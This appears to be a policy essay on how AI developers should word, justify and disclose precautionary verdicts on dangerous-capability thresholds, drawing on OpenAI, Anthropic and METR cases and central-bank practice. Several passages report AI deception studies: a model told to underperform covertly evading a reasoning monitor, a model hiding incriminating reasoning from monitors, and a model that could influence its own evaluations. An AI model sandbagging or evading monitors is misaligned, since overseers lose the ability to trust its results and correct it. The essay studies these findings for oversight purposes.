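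A model can also score low because it is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The company concluded that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This makes a low score weaker evidence, though it does not show that Astra underperformed deliberately in the real tests, because here it was following instructions. A company with such a result should report it next to the verdict.

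A verdict that a model is below a threshold is more useful when it includes how far below. Anthropic judged in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below its biological and chemical weapons threshold to need no extra protection, but warned that later models might soon reach it. For Astra, OpenAI published how far the model fell short of the Critical threshold on four tests of biological design. In one, where the model predicts how well variants of a virus will assemble, Astra scored 0.528 against a preset level of 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529, so there was no sign of progress towards that level. OpenAI also acknowledged that the levels for the other three tests were difficult to set, and that it had relied partly on a survey of 14 experts. Readers can use the gap, the trend and the reliability of the preset levels to judge roughly how long the verdict is likely to hold.

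"Cannot rule out" is the hardest of the four to interpret. OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound, so strictly speaking it can never rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. The phrase must therefore mean that the chance is too high to ignore, but that could be 2% or 60%.

It also doesn't distinguish unfinished testing from conflicting results. Astra's August verdict was based on a few days of tests, and further work settled the question in 25 days. When results conflict, the doubt can last much longer, as OpenAI's biology ratings show. A notice should make clear which kind of doubt the body has, so that readers know whether to expect an answer soon.

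A stated probability would remove much of this vagueness. If OpenAI had put the chance at about 40% on 7 August, a hospital's security team could have weighed that against the cost of bringing forward its own upgrades. The number needs a careful label, because a headline writer could easily turn "a 40% chance that Astra is Critical" into "a 40% chance of a catastrophic cyberattack". The number can also combine doubt about the model with doubt about the definition. If every expert agrees on what Astra did, but only 40% think it counts as "many" systems, a clearer definition would change that figure but more testing would not.

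Low probabilities are also hard for outsiders to check. If a body gave every model a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold and none turned out to have crossed, that result would be less than 5% likely on the body's own figures only after 59 models. At 50%, it would take five models. An AI company will not have a record of 59 models soon, so its early probabilities will show what it believes but not whether it estimates well. A range, such as "between one in five and one in two", is probably as precise as the evidence allows.

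### Earlier precautionary verdicts

Anthropic issued a precautionary verdict in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft of the model. The threshold covered models able to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". Opus 4 had clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried before.

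That notice told readers more than OpenAI's first one on Astra. Anthropic stated that it had not determined whether the protections were necessary, that it had ruled out the need for the next level up, and that it might return to the lower standard. It also reported that another new model, Claude Sonnet 4, had made smaller gains and did not approach the threshold. This comparison is valuable because it shows the company's tests could produce a negative result.

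The notice was less clear about whether Anthropic had a choice. Anthropic explained that its policy required the higher standard for any model it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below a threshold. But it also wrote that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" and that it had "proactively decided" to use ASL-3. Anthropic had decided to use ASL-3 for its next top model soon after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly to get practice with the protections.

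Whether the safeguards were required or voluntary matters when Anthropic wants to remove them. Anthropic would have to show that Opus 4 was well below the threshold before removing required safeguards, but it could drop voluntary ones sooner. The announcement set a looser test for removing the safeguards than for activating them, since Anthropic said it might lift them if it concluded merely that the model had not passed the threshold.

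OpenAI reached a similar verdict on biology two months later, in July, when it gave a High rating to ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) had warned in June that coming models would reach that level. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that its models had already been close to the threshold, and that a series of small improvements could take one past it even if no single improvement looked important. This is a good argument, because a company that compares each model only with the one before may never notice when a model crosses the threshold.

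The test results were mixed, as Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported. ChatGPT agent answered four of ten very hard biology questions, compared with an average of 1.5 for the earlier model o3, but it performed much like o3 on other tests. Seven experts who tried it thought it would most help people who already had laboratory experience. They also found mistakes that could set a partly trained user back by months.

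Readers again drew different conclusions. Fortune (2025) said the rating meant that the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which presented the threshold's definition as a finding about the model. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for choosing the High rating without definitive evidence and recommended that other developers do the same.

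OpenAI kept using the formula, and repeated the sentence about definitive evidence almost word for word for GPT-5. More than a year after the first such rating, the Astra system card still described the model as "precautionarily" High in biology, although its summary said OpenAI had "determined" that Astra reaches that level. For cyber, the company turned precaution into a standing assumption. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* said OpenAI was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'". The assumption was sensible, because the scores of OpenAI's models in hacking contests had risen from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025.

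A precautionary verdict becomes less informative the more often a company gives it, even where the safeguards remain justified. Suppose that 2 of a company's 20 models have crossed a threshold. If the company gives the verdict to four models, including both of those, a reader who sees one should put the chance of a real crossing at 50%. If it gives the verdict to all 20, the chance is 10%, which is what the reader would have guessed without any notice. The two dangerous models are equally well protected either way, but giving the verdict to all 20 restricts another 16 models for no benefit.

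A body that intends to apply safeguards to every new model should therefore announce this policy once and keep "cannot rule out" for findings about a particular model. With each finding, it should explain what changed since the last model and what evidence would settle the question. OpenAI did part of this for Astra when it wrote that laboratory studies of how much the model helps people might change its biology rating. OpenAI gave no date for the studies, so the precautionary rating could continue indefinitely.

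### When to treat a model as having crossed

A body that is unsure still has to choose safeguards, and it can make two kinds of mistake. If the model has not crossed, strong safeguards impose a needless cost, N, in computing, delay and legitimate work that customers cannot do. If the model has crossed and the body treats it as though it had not, the cost is M, the extra harm that stronger safeguards would have prevented. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed. The expected costs of the two choices are:

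treat the model as having crossed: (1 − p) × N

treat the model as not having crossed: p × M

Precaution is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × N. Rearranging gives the cutoff:

p > N / (N + M)

If needless safeguards cause a loss of 1 and a missed crossing causes a loss of 19, the cutoff for applying safeguards is a 1/20, or 5%, probability of a crossing. At 5%, both choices have an expected loss of 0.95. At 10%, the expected loss is 0.90 with safeguards and 1.90 without them.

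| Cost of a missed crossing, compared with needless safeguards | Treat the model as having crossed when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 4 times as high | 20% |
| 19 times as high | 5% |
| 99 times as high | 1% |

A body can believe that a model has probably not crossed a threshold and still be right to treat it as if it had. Drafters should explain this, because otherwise readers will take the safeguards as a sign that the company privately believes the model has crossed it.

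The cost of a missed crossing, M, is smaller than the cost of a catastrophe because most missed crossings would not lead to one. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, a missed crossing would raise its probability by one percentage point, and stronger safeguards would prevent half of that increase. M is then $500 million. If needless safeguards would cost $50 million, the cutoff is about 9%.

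Different safeguards also have different cutoffs. Suppose that omitting a needed safeguard would do 19 units of harm. If unnecessary monitoring would do 1 unit of harm, monitoring is worthwhile when the chance that it is needed is above 5%. If unnecessarily halting a training run would do 6 units, halting is worthwhile only above 24%. A body that puts the chance at 10% could reasonably add the monitoring and let the training continue, so a notice should link each safeguard to the finding separately.

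The choice of whose losses to count matters even more. The company pays for much of the delay and computing, but a missed crossing would mostly hurt people outside it. If the company counts only 4 of the 19 units of harm as its own loss, its cutoff rises from 5% to 20%. It could then run excellent tests, honestly estimate the probability at 10%, and still leave the public less protected than the public would want.

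The main reason to publish the probability cutoff is that outsiders could then argue about the company's values separately from its tests. They could also notice if the company became more tolerant of risk after a competitor's launch. OpenAI's framework gives no probability at which a model counts as possibly Critical, and Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far below" doesn't specify one either. With a published cutoff of 5%, "cannot rule out" would mean at least a 5% chance that the model had crossed the threshold, and "not crossed" would mean a smaller chance.

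The company can publish a useful cutoff even if it is unsure how much worse a missed crossing is than needless safeguards. If a missed crossing is 15 times as bad instead of 19, the cutoff moves only from 5% to about 6%. It would be enough to publish the order of magnitude, meaning whether the company acts at one chance in two, in ten or in a hundred. Staff could still lower an estimate from 6% to 4% to avoid the safeguards, but they can skew estimates under any rule, and a published cutoff at least gives an outside reviewer something to check them against.

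### Wording the finding

Once a body has set a cutoff, it can state a precautionary verdict briefly and clearly: "We have not determined whether this model has crossed the threshold. We think there is at least a 5% chance that it has, so we are applying the safeguards for models that have." The rest of the statement should explain the threshold, what the body tested, and which questions remain unresolved.

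The notice should quote the threshold exactly. OpenAI's framework defines part of the Critical level in terms of a "tool-augmented model", but the company omitted that qualifier when it set out the definition in August and September. Its plain-language explanation on 1 September restored the idea with "the right tools and access" but made the bar sound lower in three other ways. It changed "hardened real-world critical systems" to "well-protected systems", dropped the requirement to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and replaced "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step".

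The 2025 biology notice similarly left out part of the threshold. The framework measures the help a model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021, but OpenAI's summary omitted that baseline. Without it, readers may assume that a High model offers much more help than today's search engines and other AI systems. A plain explanation still helps most readers, but it should follow the exact text, not replace it.

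The notice should also identify the version of the model, its tools and the safeguards active during testing. OpenAI did this well on 1 September when it noted that its benchmark results reflected Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive security work, rather than the ordinary product. Astra had web access, a very high effort setting and up to 64 helper agents for the browser and operating system attacks. Few customers will use it that way, although a well-funded attacker might.

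Safeguards can hide an ability as well. On one biology test, Astra answered 63% of questions correctly, below the experts' 80%, but it refused many of the others. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to get an upper limit, the score rose to 90%. Whether Astra scores above or below the experts therefore depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. A name like "Astra" also doesn't identify which version the finding covers, since OpenAI used it for a family of models that was still growing.

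Finally, the notice should state the model's capability separately from the risk that remains after safeguards. Fortune's phrase "'Critical' cybersecurity risk" mixed the two. In its September notice, OpenAI claimed separately that Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards were adequate. The evidence for each claim is different. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in a set of tests designed to trick it, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That result supports the claim about safeguards but doesn't show whether Astra met the threshold.

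Each claim also needs its doubts stated beside it. When OpenAI released Astra, it disclosed that the model was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. Because those monitors are one of the safeguards, the disclosure weakens the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the two belong together. The overview instead listed the disclosure fifth of seven points, after four about improvements and protections.

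## Publishing the reasons and marking what is withheld

To check a determination rather than take it on trust, readers need the evidence and the steps by which the decision body reached its conclusion. Drafters will find little guidance on how to present these. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) left communication and reporting out of their survey of the field, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, to keep it manageable.

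The most instructive case is Anthropic's judgement in February 2026 on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Anthropic published much of its reasoning, and an outside group then examined it with access to unpublished material.

### What a reader needs

| Part of the reasoning | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Threat | Who could be harmed, and how, if the model had the ability |
| Tests | What each test measured, the score that would have changed the verdict, and what the test cannot show |
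| Effort to draw out the ability | The tools, instructions, time and number of attempts the model had, and whether testers removed its refusals |
| Expert judgement | Who the experts were, how the body chose them, the exact question and all the answers |
| Counter-evidence | The results that point the other way, and why the body gave them less weight |
| Inference | Each step from the evidence to the verdict, with the weakest step identified |

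A biology trial in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 shows why readers need the passing score as well as the result. Experts with doctorates used the model to help them write instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered that figure to 1.8, which makes the warning harder to trigger. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which would not have triggered the warning under either figure. Readers can confirm this only because Anthropic published the old figure next to the new one.

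Anthropic also disclosed that this group had three days for the task, while an earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 had four. The earlier group averaged 5.6 failures. A reader who didn't know about the difference in time might have concluded that the newer model was less helpful.

Anthropic reported that, to draw out dangerous abilities, it had tested Opus 4.6 at several stages of training, including versions not trained to refuse harmful requests. For many of these abilities, it reported the highest score from any version.

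### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6

Under the policy in force when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, a model crossed the AI research threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". If Opus 4.6 had crossed it, the policy would have required a level of security that the model already had, and a written argument that Anthropic had reduced the risk from a model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level.

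Anthropic had built automated tests to rule out a crossing. By February, Opus 4.6 had passed most of them.

| Task | Level Anthropic had set | Opus 4.6's result |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 300 times faster, equal to about 40 hours of expert work | 190 times with standard tools, 427 times with experimental ones |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times faster |
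| Research tasks modelled on Anthropic's own work | 0.6 | 0.612 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, harder cases | 90% | 66% |

Results this high could not rule out that the threshold had been crossed, but they did not establish it either, because a researcher also has to manage vague projects for weeks at a time.

Anthropic's finding instead rested "primarily" on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that organises a model's work). A "yes" meant a probability above 50%. Eleven answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do it.

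Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the last two answers. Several had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey, for example by doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It summarised the result as 0 out of 16.

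Checking contradictory answers is sensible, but Anthropic described contacting only the people whose answers suggested the threshold had been crossed. If five people could misread the threshold as easier to meet than it was, some of the other 11 could have misread it as harder. Asking all 16 to confirm their answers would have caught both kinds of mistake.

Staff also reported in the survey that the model lacked "taste", struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. They estimated that it had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. So wide a range suggests either that their jobs were very different or that they did a good deal of guessing. Separately, Anthropic looked at how its staff used the model and found many real tasks that it failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

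Anthropic was candid about how weak its case for ruling out a crossing was. It called its reasons "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said Opus 4.6 was in a "gray zone". It also disclosed that staff short of time had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, which could let a misaligned model influence its own results. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The same day it published a Sabotage Risk Report, which contained the argument about misaligned goals that would have been required if the model had crossed the threshold.

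Anthropic therefore announced that the model had not crossed the threshold, but did most of what it would have done if the model had crossed it. A precautionary verdict would have described Anthropic's position better, since the company acknowledged "uncertainty around whether this threshold has been reached". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi thought the release was right but that the system for deciding it had broken down, though he thought every other company's system was worse. He responded to the reliance on a staff survey with "Yikes".

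### What METR found

Later that month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) used the survey to support a much broader claim, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was "very low". Its argument had four steps:

1. Opus 4.6 cannot do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It therefore cannot automate AI research as a whole.
3. AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so the model cannot automate those either.
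4. Without full automation, the risk of catastrophe is very low.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined this argument in March and April. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, an internal review and other unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence "inadequate to establish this".

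The survey's most serious flaw was its answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so staff who put the probability at 1% and staff who put it at 49% would have given the same answer. Even if all 16 people had chosen that option without any follow-up, there could still have been a substantial chance that the model had crossed the threshold. A body that applies safeguards at a 5% probability could not have used this survey to decide whether to apply them.

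The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title referred to the next safety level, and staff read in the opening that their answers were a main input in ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor problem. It also had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured the five people Anthropic contacted, though METR had seen only summaries of those conversations.

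METR also doubted that staff could estimate the model's abilities accurately, because of its experience with randomised trials of AI tools. In its best-known trial, published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. This suggests that the impressions of Anthropic's staff were a poor substitute for measurement. It does not suggest that they underrated Opus 4.6, because the programmers in the trial overrated AI.

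The small sample was a lesser concern. If one in ten of Anthropic's technical staff believed the model had crossed the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them almost one time in five. A larger survey would reduce that risk but would not fix the answer options.

Two of METR's objections concerned the later steps of the argument. The first was that Anthropic had not explained why AI research should be an early indicator for fields such as biology or cybersecurity. METR thought this was probably true but wanted evidence, such as a comparison of how models perform against experts in each field. The second was that progress could become dangerously fast without AI automating all of the research, for example if models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

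METR accepted the determination mainly because of evidence from outside the Risk Report. METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had substantially automated any risky field. Some of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its determination. The determination was probably right, but the published reasons did not justify Anthropic's confidence in it.

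The review led to two wording corrections. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, because one of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had also left out the word "modest" when describing the scaffolding improvements that staff were asked to imagine, which made the result sound slightly stronger. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points and issued an updated review on that basis alongside the original. Its other criticisms remained because they concerned the survey itself, which rewording the summary could not fix.

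METR recommended that future surveys use neutral wording, include more participants, describe how long each had used the model, and either offer an option below 1% or let participants enter their own percentage. It also suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently the company's training methods use computing power.

Anthropic could have summarized the survey accurately with only a few more words: "Eleven of 16 staff thought replacement unlikely, and five thought it likely or already possible. After we contacted those five, four changed their answers and one did not answer directly." It could also have published the questionnaire, which contained no dangerous information. Outsiders would have seen the problem with the answer options immediately.

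### Publishing in layers

The system card for Opus 4.6 runs to more than 200 pages. On page 14, Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Five contrary answers appear on pages 186 and 187. The Risk Report repeated the summary but left out the original split, so readers had to follow a link to another document to find it.

Central banks publish long explanations in layers. The Federal Reserve issues a short statement on the day of a decision, minutes three weeks later, and its policymakers' forecasts four times a year. Since 2015 the Bank of England has released its decision and minutes together, along with a full forecast report when it produces one. A decision body could use a similar structure.

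| Layer | Contents | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, one page | The verdict, the exact threshold, the safeguards, the main reason and the strongest reason for doubt | Users, journalists, investors |
| Account of the reasons, five to ten pages | All six parts of the reasoning | Defenders, governments, rival developers, staff |
| Evidence file, as long as necessary | Test methods, full results, questionnaires, outside reviews and a list of redactions | Researchers and specialist evaluators |

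The statement and the account of the reasons should appear together, as the Bank of England's decisions and minutes do, rather than weeks apart, as the Federal Reserve's do. Otherwise journalists will interpret the verdict before they have the reasons, as they did with Astra in August. If the evidence file is not ready, the statement should give a date for it.

The layers also have to agree. The short version can leave out detail, but it should include any fact that would change how a reader interprets the headline. By that standard, the five positive answers belonged on page 14.

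Research on central banks suggests that the short layer accounts for most of the effect on the public. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber, in *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (2022), gave nearly 20,000 Americans different information about monetary policy. Telling people only the Federal Reserve's inflation target changed their forecasts about as much as giving them its whole policy statement. A news article about the same meeting had roughly half the effect. This is a reason to show users the essential sentence directly, perhaps in the product, instead of relying on the press to report it.

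Changing someone's forecast is different from helping them understand. Bholat, Broughton and colleagues tested understanding in *Enhancing Central Bank Communications Using Simple and Relatable Information* (2019). People who read a simple visual summary of a Bank of England report understood its message better than people who read the traditional text, and those who read a version that related the message to everyday life understood it better still. The European Central Bank trial described earlier found no benefit from adding topics such as climate risk, but the British version explained the same subject in familiar terms instead of adding new ones. A notice on cyber abilities could relate its message to everyday life by telling readers to install updates sooner.

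For investors, consistent wording may matter as much as simple wording. *Starting from a Blank Page?* (Ehrmann and Talmi, 2020) found that markets were generally calmer when a Bank of Canada statement closely resembled the previous one, and moved much more when the bank made large changes after a run of similar statements. *Does More Complex Language in FOMC Decisions Impact Financial Markets?* (Smales and Apergis, 2017) linked more complex language in the Federal Reserve's statements to more trading and larger price swings. That link is hard to interpret because the statements became more complex during and after the 2008 financial crisis, when markets had other reasons to be unsettled.

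A decision body should therefore reuse its standard wording where nothing has changed and point out what has changed. Anthropic, for example, repeated a paragraph from the Opus 4.5 system card about the growing difficulty of ruling out its thresholds, and told readers it was doing so. Investors reading a company's first notice have no earlier text to compare it with, which is another reason to explain the threshold fully there.

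### What a company may withhold

Some evidence is too dangerous to publish, and some would help competitors without helping readers. Anthropic's policy and California's SB 53 both allow redactions, but on different terms.

| | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Legal duties, including contracts; intellectual property; public safety; privacy; other reasons the policy does not list | Trade secrets; the developer's cybersecurity; public safety; national security; compliance with the law |
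| Limit | Anthropic aims to minimise redactions | The redaction must be necessary to protect one of these interests |
| What readers learn | That each redaction exists and, where possible, a brief reason | The character of the redaction and its justification, as far as the reason for secrecy allows |
| Records | Anthropic shares the full report with at least 200 staff | The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years |

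SB 53 is stricter than Anthropic about the grounds for redaction, because it allows only the grounds it lists, while Anthropic's list is open-ended. The duty to keep records is also valuable because, if a model later causes harm, investigators can compare what the company knew with what it published. An official who approves a misleading redaction therefore runs a real risk of exposure.

The SB 53 rules apply only to documents that the law requires, such as safety frameworks and transparency reports, so they do not cover a voluntary notice about an unreleased model. Companies should follow the rules anyway, since much of the material in the notice is likely to reappear in the transparency report when the model launches.

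Outside reviews have generally supported Anthropic's marked redactions. In the Opus 4.6 Sabotage Risk Report, Anthropic said it had removed text that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. It had shown the full text to its internal Stress-Testing Team and to technical staff more broadly, and planned to show it to some outside reviewers, whom it asked to comment on the cuts. METR (2026) read the full report and assessed the decisions to omit five passages from the public version. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had found that report's redactions justified on balance and accurately marked.

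METR's own practice has been less complete. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR let participating companies remove non-public information about themselves, and told readers about a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and that the report did not mark the removal of some interesting supporting details. A numbered list of removals, even without descriptions, would have given readers some idea of how much was missing.

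### How secrecy can hide a weak argument

When a redaction is marked, readers know that something is missing but not how much the conclusion depends on it. The February Risk Report includes a section on Claude Gov, a model that Anthropic adapted to refuse fewer requests in classified government work. Anthropic concluded that there was "no reason for specific concern around sabotage risk in these models". In a footnote to that sentence, Anthropic says it removed some content to protect intellectual property. The missing text might support the conclusion, qualify it, or contain only technical background. The report's contents page lists another item only as "Appendix redacted", without its subject.

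Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding a problem in either place. But a company with a weak argument could use the same labels, and readers couldn't tell the difference. Intellectual property is the easiest justification to abuse because it covers so much of what a company does. A better label would describe what the missing passage contributes to the argument: "We removed a description of how we trained this model. It does not affect our conclusion."

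Evidence can also stay secret without any redaction. METR noted that the section on automated research contained no redactions for it to review, yet relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including the full survey. Anthropic could follow its rule to mark every redaction and still withhold evidence by leaving it out of the draft.

The biology chapter of the Opus 4.6 system card has a similar gap. Anthropic wrote that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation spent a week testing whether the model could give biology experts accurate laboratory instructions and useful ideas, but did not report the findings or explain why it left them out. There may be good national security reasons for withholding the findings, but Anthropic could have added a sentence saying whether they supported the verdict.

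Anthropic's policy requires outside review of heavily redacted reports only once a model has crossed the automated research threshold, so the review does not close this gap. If Anthropic decides that a model has *not* crossed and keeps most of its reasons secret, the policy does not require anyone outside to check them. This is backwards, because missing a crossing is usually the worse mistake. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review whether or not a model has crossed, but it had not done so for the August 2026 Risk Report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026).

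That August report also shows that a document can be both candid and secretive. Anthropic disclosed, despite the embarrassment, that for 11 months its filters against biological weapons had not run on about 133 million exchanges involving some 50,000 outside workers. Yet according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic entirely cut another incident that Claude's review of the report had rated among the most informative. Zvi thought better of Anthropic after reading the report, assuming it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

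A decision body can test for this problem before it publishes by giving the public version to a qualified person who has seen nothing else and asking for the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. If the body's own estimate is 3% and the reader's is 30%, the published reasons do not support the verdict. The body should then either release more evidence, or state that its conclusion depends on withheld material and have an outsider review that material. METR in effect applied this test late, when it wrote of the February report that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the published evidence.

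### Handling dangerous detail

Some results would help an attacker, such as an unfixed software flaw or the laboratory step where a model is most useful. A body can follow four steps to withhold these results and still give readers something to check.

1. **Publish the conclusion and how confident the body is.** A verdict rarely reveals a method, so the body should almost never need to hide it.
2. **Describe the kind of evidence and its effect.** Readers should learn whether it was a laboratory trial, an automated test or an expert's opinion, and which way it moved the estimate.
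3. **Name who has read the full version.** "Outside experts" is too vague. Readers need the organisation, and should know whether it saw everything or only a summary.
4. **Set a date for reviewing the decision to withhold.** Otherwise a temporary precaution tends to become permanent.

A notice that followed these steps might read: "We think there is a 25% chance that this model has crossed the threshold. We are withholding the results of one laboratory trial because they would show which steps the model helps with most. Without that trial, our estimate would be 10%. Our board's safety committee and the UK AI Security Institute have read the full results. We will review this redaction by 1 June."

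The two probabilities are the most useful part. A move from 10% to 25% implies that the trial's result was about three times as likely if the model had crossed the threshold as if it had not. The institute could confirm that this was a reasonable reading without revealing anything about the laboratory work. If the two figures had been 10% and 11%, readers would know that the secret evidence had barely changed the estimate.

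Describing the evidence carries some risk. If a company tests one unusual route to a weapon and announces that the result alarmed it, the announcement may draw attention to that route. The body can then use a broader description, such as "a biology trial", and let the outside reader confirm that it is not misleading.

The review date should depend on how long the detail will stay dangerous. A company can usually publish a software flaw once the software's developers have fixed it and most users have installed the update, which may take a few months. Knowledge about making a pathogen does not become safe in the same way. A review may still allow part of a biology result to be published, such as the number of participants and how their scores compared with those of people working without the model.

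## Recording votes and dissent

A company may have good reason to withhold a laboratory result, but withholding how its decision-makers voted is harder to justify, since knowing that the vote was six to three would not help an attacker. The usual objection is that members will speak less freely if outsiders can learn what they said, and members who are also employees may fear for their jobs. Central banks have tried several compromises between openness and candour, and an accident at the Federal Reserve in 1993 let economists measure how committee members' behaviour changes when they learn that the public will read their debates.

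### The options

| Format | What readers learn | Central banks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| No published vote | The decision, and whatever the chair says about the discussion | European Central Bank |
| Count only | How large the minority was | New Zealand, until 2026 |
| Named votes | Who disagreed, and whether the same people keep disagreeing | Federal Reserve, Bank of England, New Zealand since 2026 |
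| Signed minority statement | Why they disagreed | Federal Reserve, usually in a sentence |
| Transcript after a delay | How members argued | Federal Reserve after five years; Bank of England after eight, for part of the meeting |

The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee has 19 members when every seat is full, of whom 12 vote at a time. Since March 2002, its statement on the day of a decision has named those who voted for and against, with a reason for each dissent. In December 2010, ten members voted for the policy and Thomas Hoenig voted against it. The statement announcing the decision explained in one sentence that Hoenig thought continued easy money would increase the risk of future financial imbalances and eventually raise expected inflation.

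The nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee are individually accountable to Parliament, whereas the Federal Reserve's committee answers to Congress as a body. This may be one reason the Bank of England's members dissent more. *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) put the dissent rate at 17% of votes at the Bank of England in the years after mid-1998 and 7.5% at the Federal Reserve between 1989 and 1997.

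The European Central Bank does not publish its council's votes, though its president may reveal at the press conference that some members disagreed. Defenders of this practice usually argue that if votes were public, governments might press the heads of their national central banks, who sit on the council, to vote for national interests. Department heads who sit on a panel at an AI company could face similar pressure from their own departments.

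New Zealand's monetary policy committee aims for consensus. When it had to vote in 2025, it published only the count, such as four to two in August. In a committee of six, outsiders will try to guess who the two dissenters were, and a wrong guess is unfair to the member they pick. The committee moved to named votes in 2026, which is too recent to show whether naming members changes how they vote.

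### What a vote count reveals

Suppose nine members judge independently whether a model has crossed a threshold, and each is right 70% of the time. A reader who starts with even odds needs to know only the margin, which is the number of votes for the majority minus the number against:

odds that the majority is right = (0.7 / 0.3)^margin

| Vote | Margin | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
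| 5–4 | 1 | 70% |
| 6–3 | 3 | 93% |
| 7–2 | 5 | 98.6% |
| 8–1 | 7 | 99.7% |
| 9–0 | 9 | 99.95% |

A 5–4 vote is worth no more than one member's opinion, because the other eight votes cancel out. If a notice reports only what "the committee determined", readers cannot tell a 5–4 vote from a unanimous one.

The table also shows why a simple majority is a poor rule for precautionary verdicts. If six members think the model has not crossed the threshold and three think it has, there is still a 7% chance that it has. A body that applies safeguards once the probability reaches 5% should apply them here, despite the vote. It would do better to ask each member for a probability, then publish the median and the range.

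Members of real committees do not judge independently, and this matters most when they are unanimous. Suppose that on one occasion in ten, all the members simply follow the chair, who is also right 70% of the time, and that otherwise they judge for themselves. The majority in a 9–0 vote is then only 78% likely to be right, because most unanimous votes come from the occasions when everyone followed the chair. The majority in an 8–1 vote is still 99.7% likely to be right, since the dissent shows that the members were not all following. Shared evidence has the same effect, because an error in a benchmark that all nine members rely on can mislead all of them.

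This example is extreme because a real committee is more likely to have a few followers at every meeting than nine followers at some of them. But an unbroken record of unanimous votes should make readers wonder how much the members rely on one another.

Recording how each member voted can also change how readers interpret the count. Suppose four members always vote with the chair, and the other four judge for themselves and all disagree. The chair wins 5–4, but the vote contains only five independent judgements, and four of them are on the losing side. If each independent judgement has a 70% chance of being right, a reader who knew about the pattern would give the majority a 7% chance of being right, while a reader who saw only the count would give it 70%. Readers can detect this pattern only from named votes across a series of decisions.

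### Dissent as a clue to later decisions

In 2004, Petra Gerlach-Kristen tested whether votes at the Bank of England helped predict its later decisions, using the gap between the average rate members voted for and the rate the committee set. If six members vote to keep the rate at 5% and three vote for 5.25%, the average is about 5.08% and the gap is 0.08 percentage points. A later increase was more likely when the gap was positive, even allowing for what financial markets already expected.

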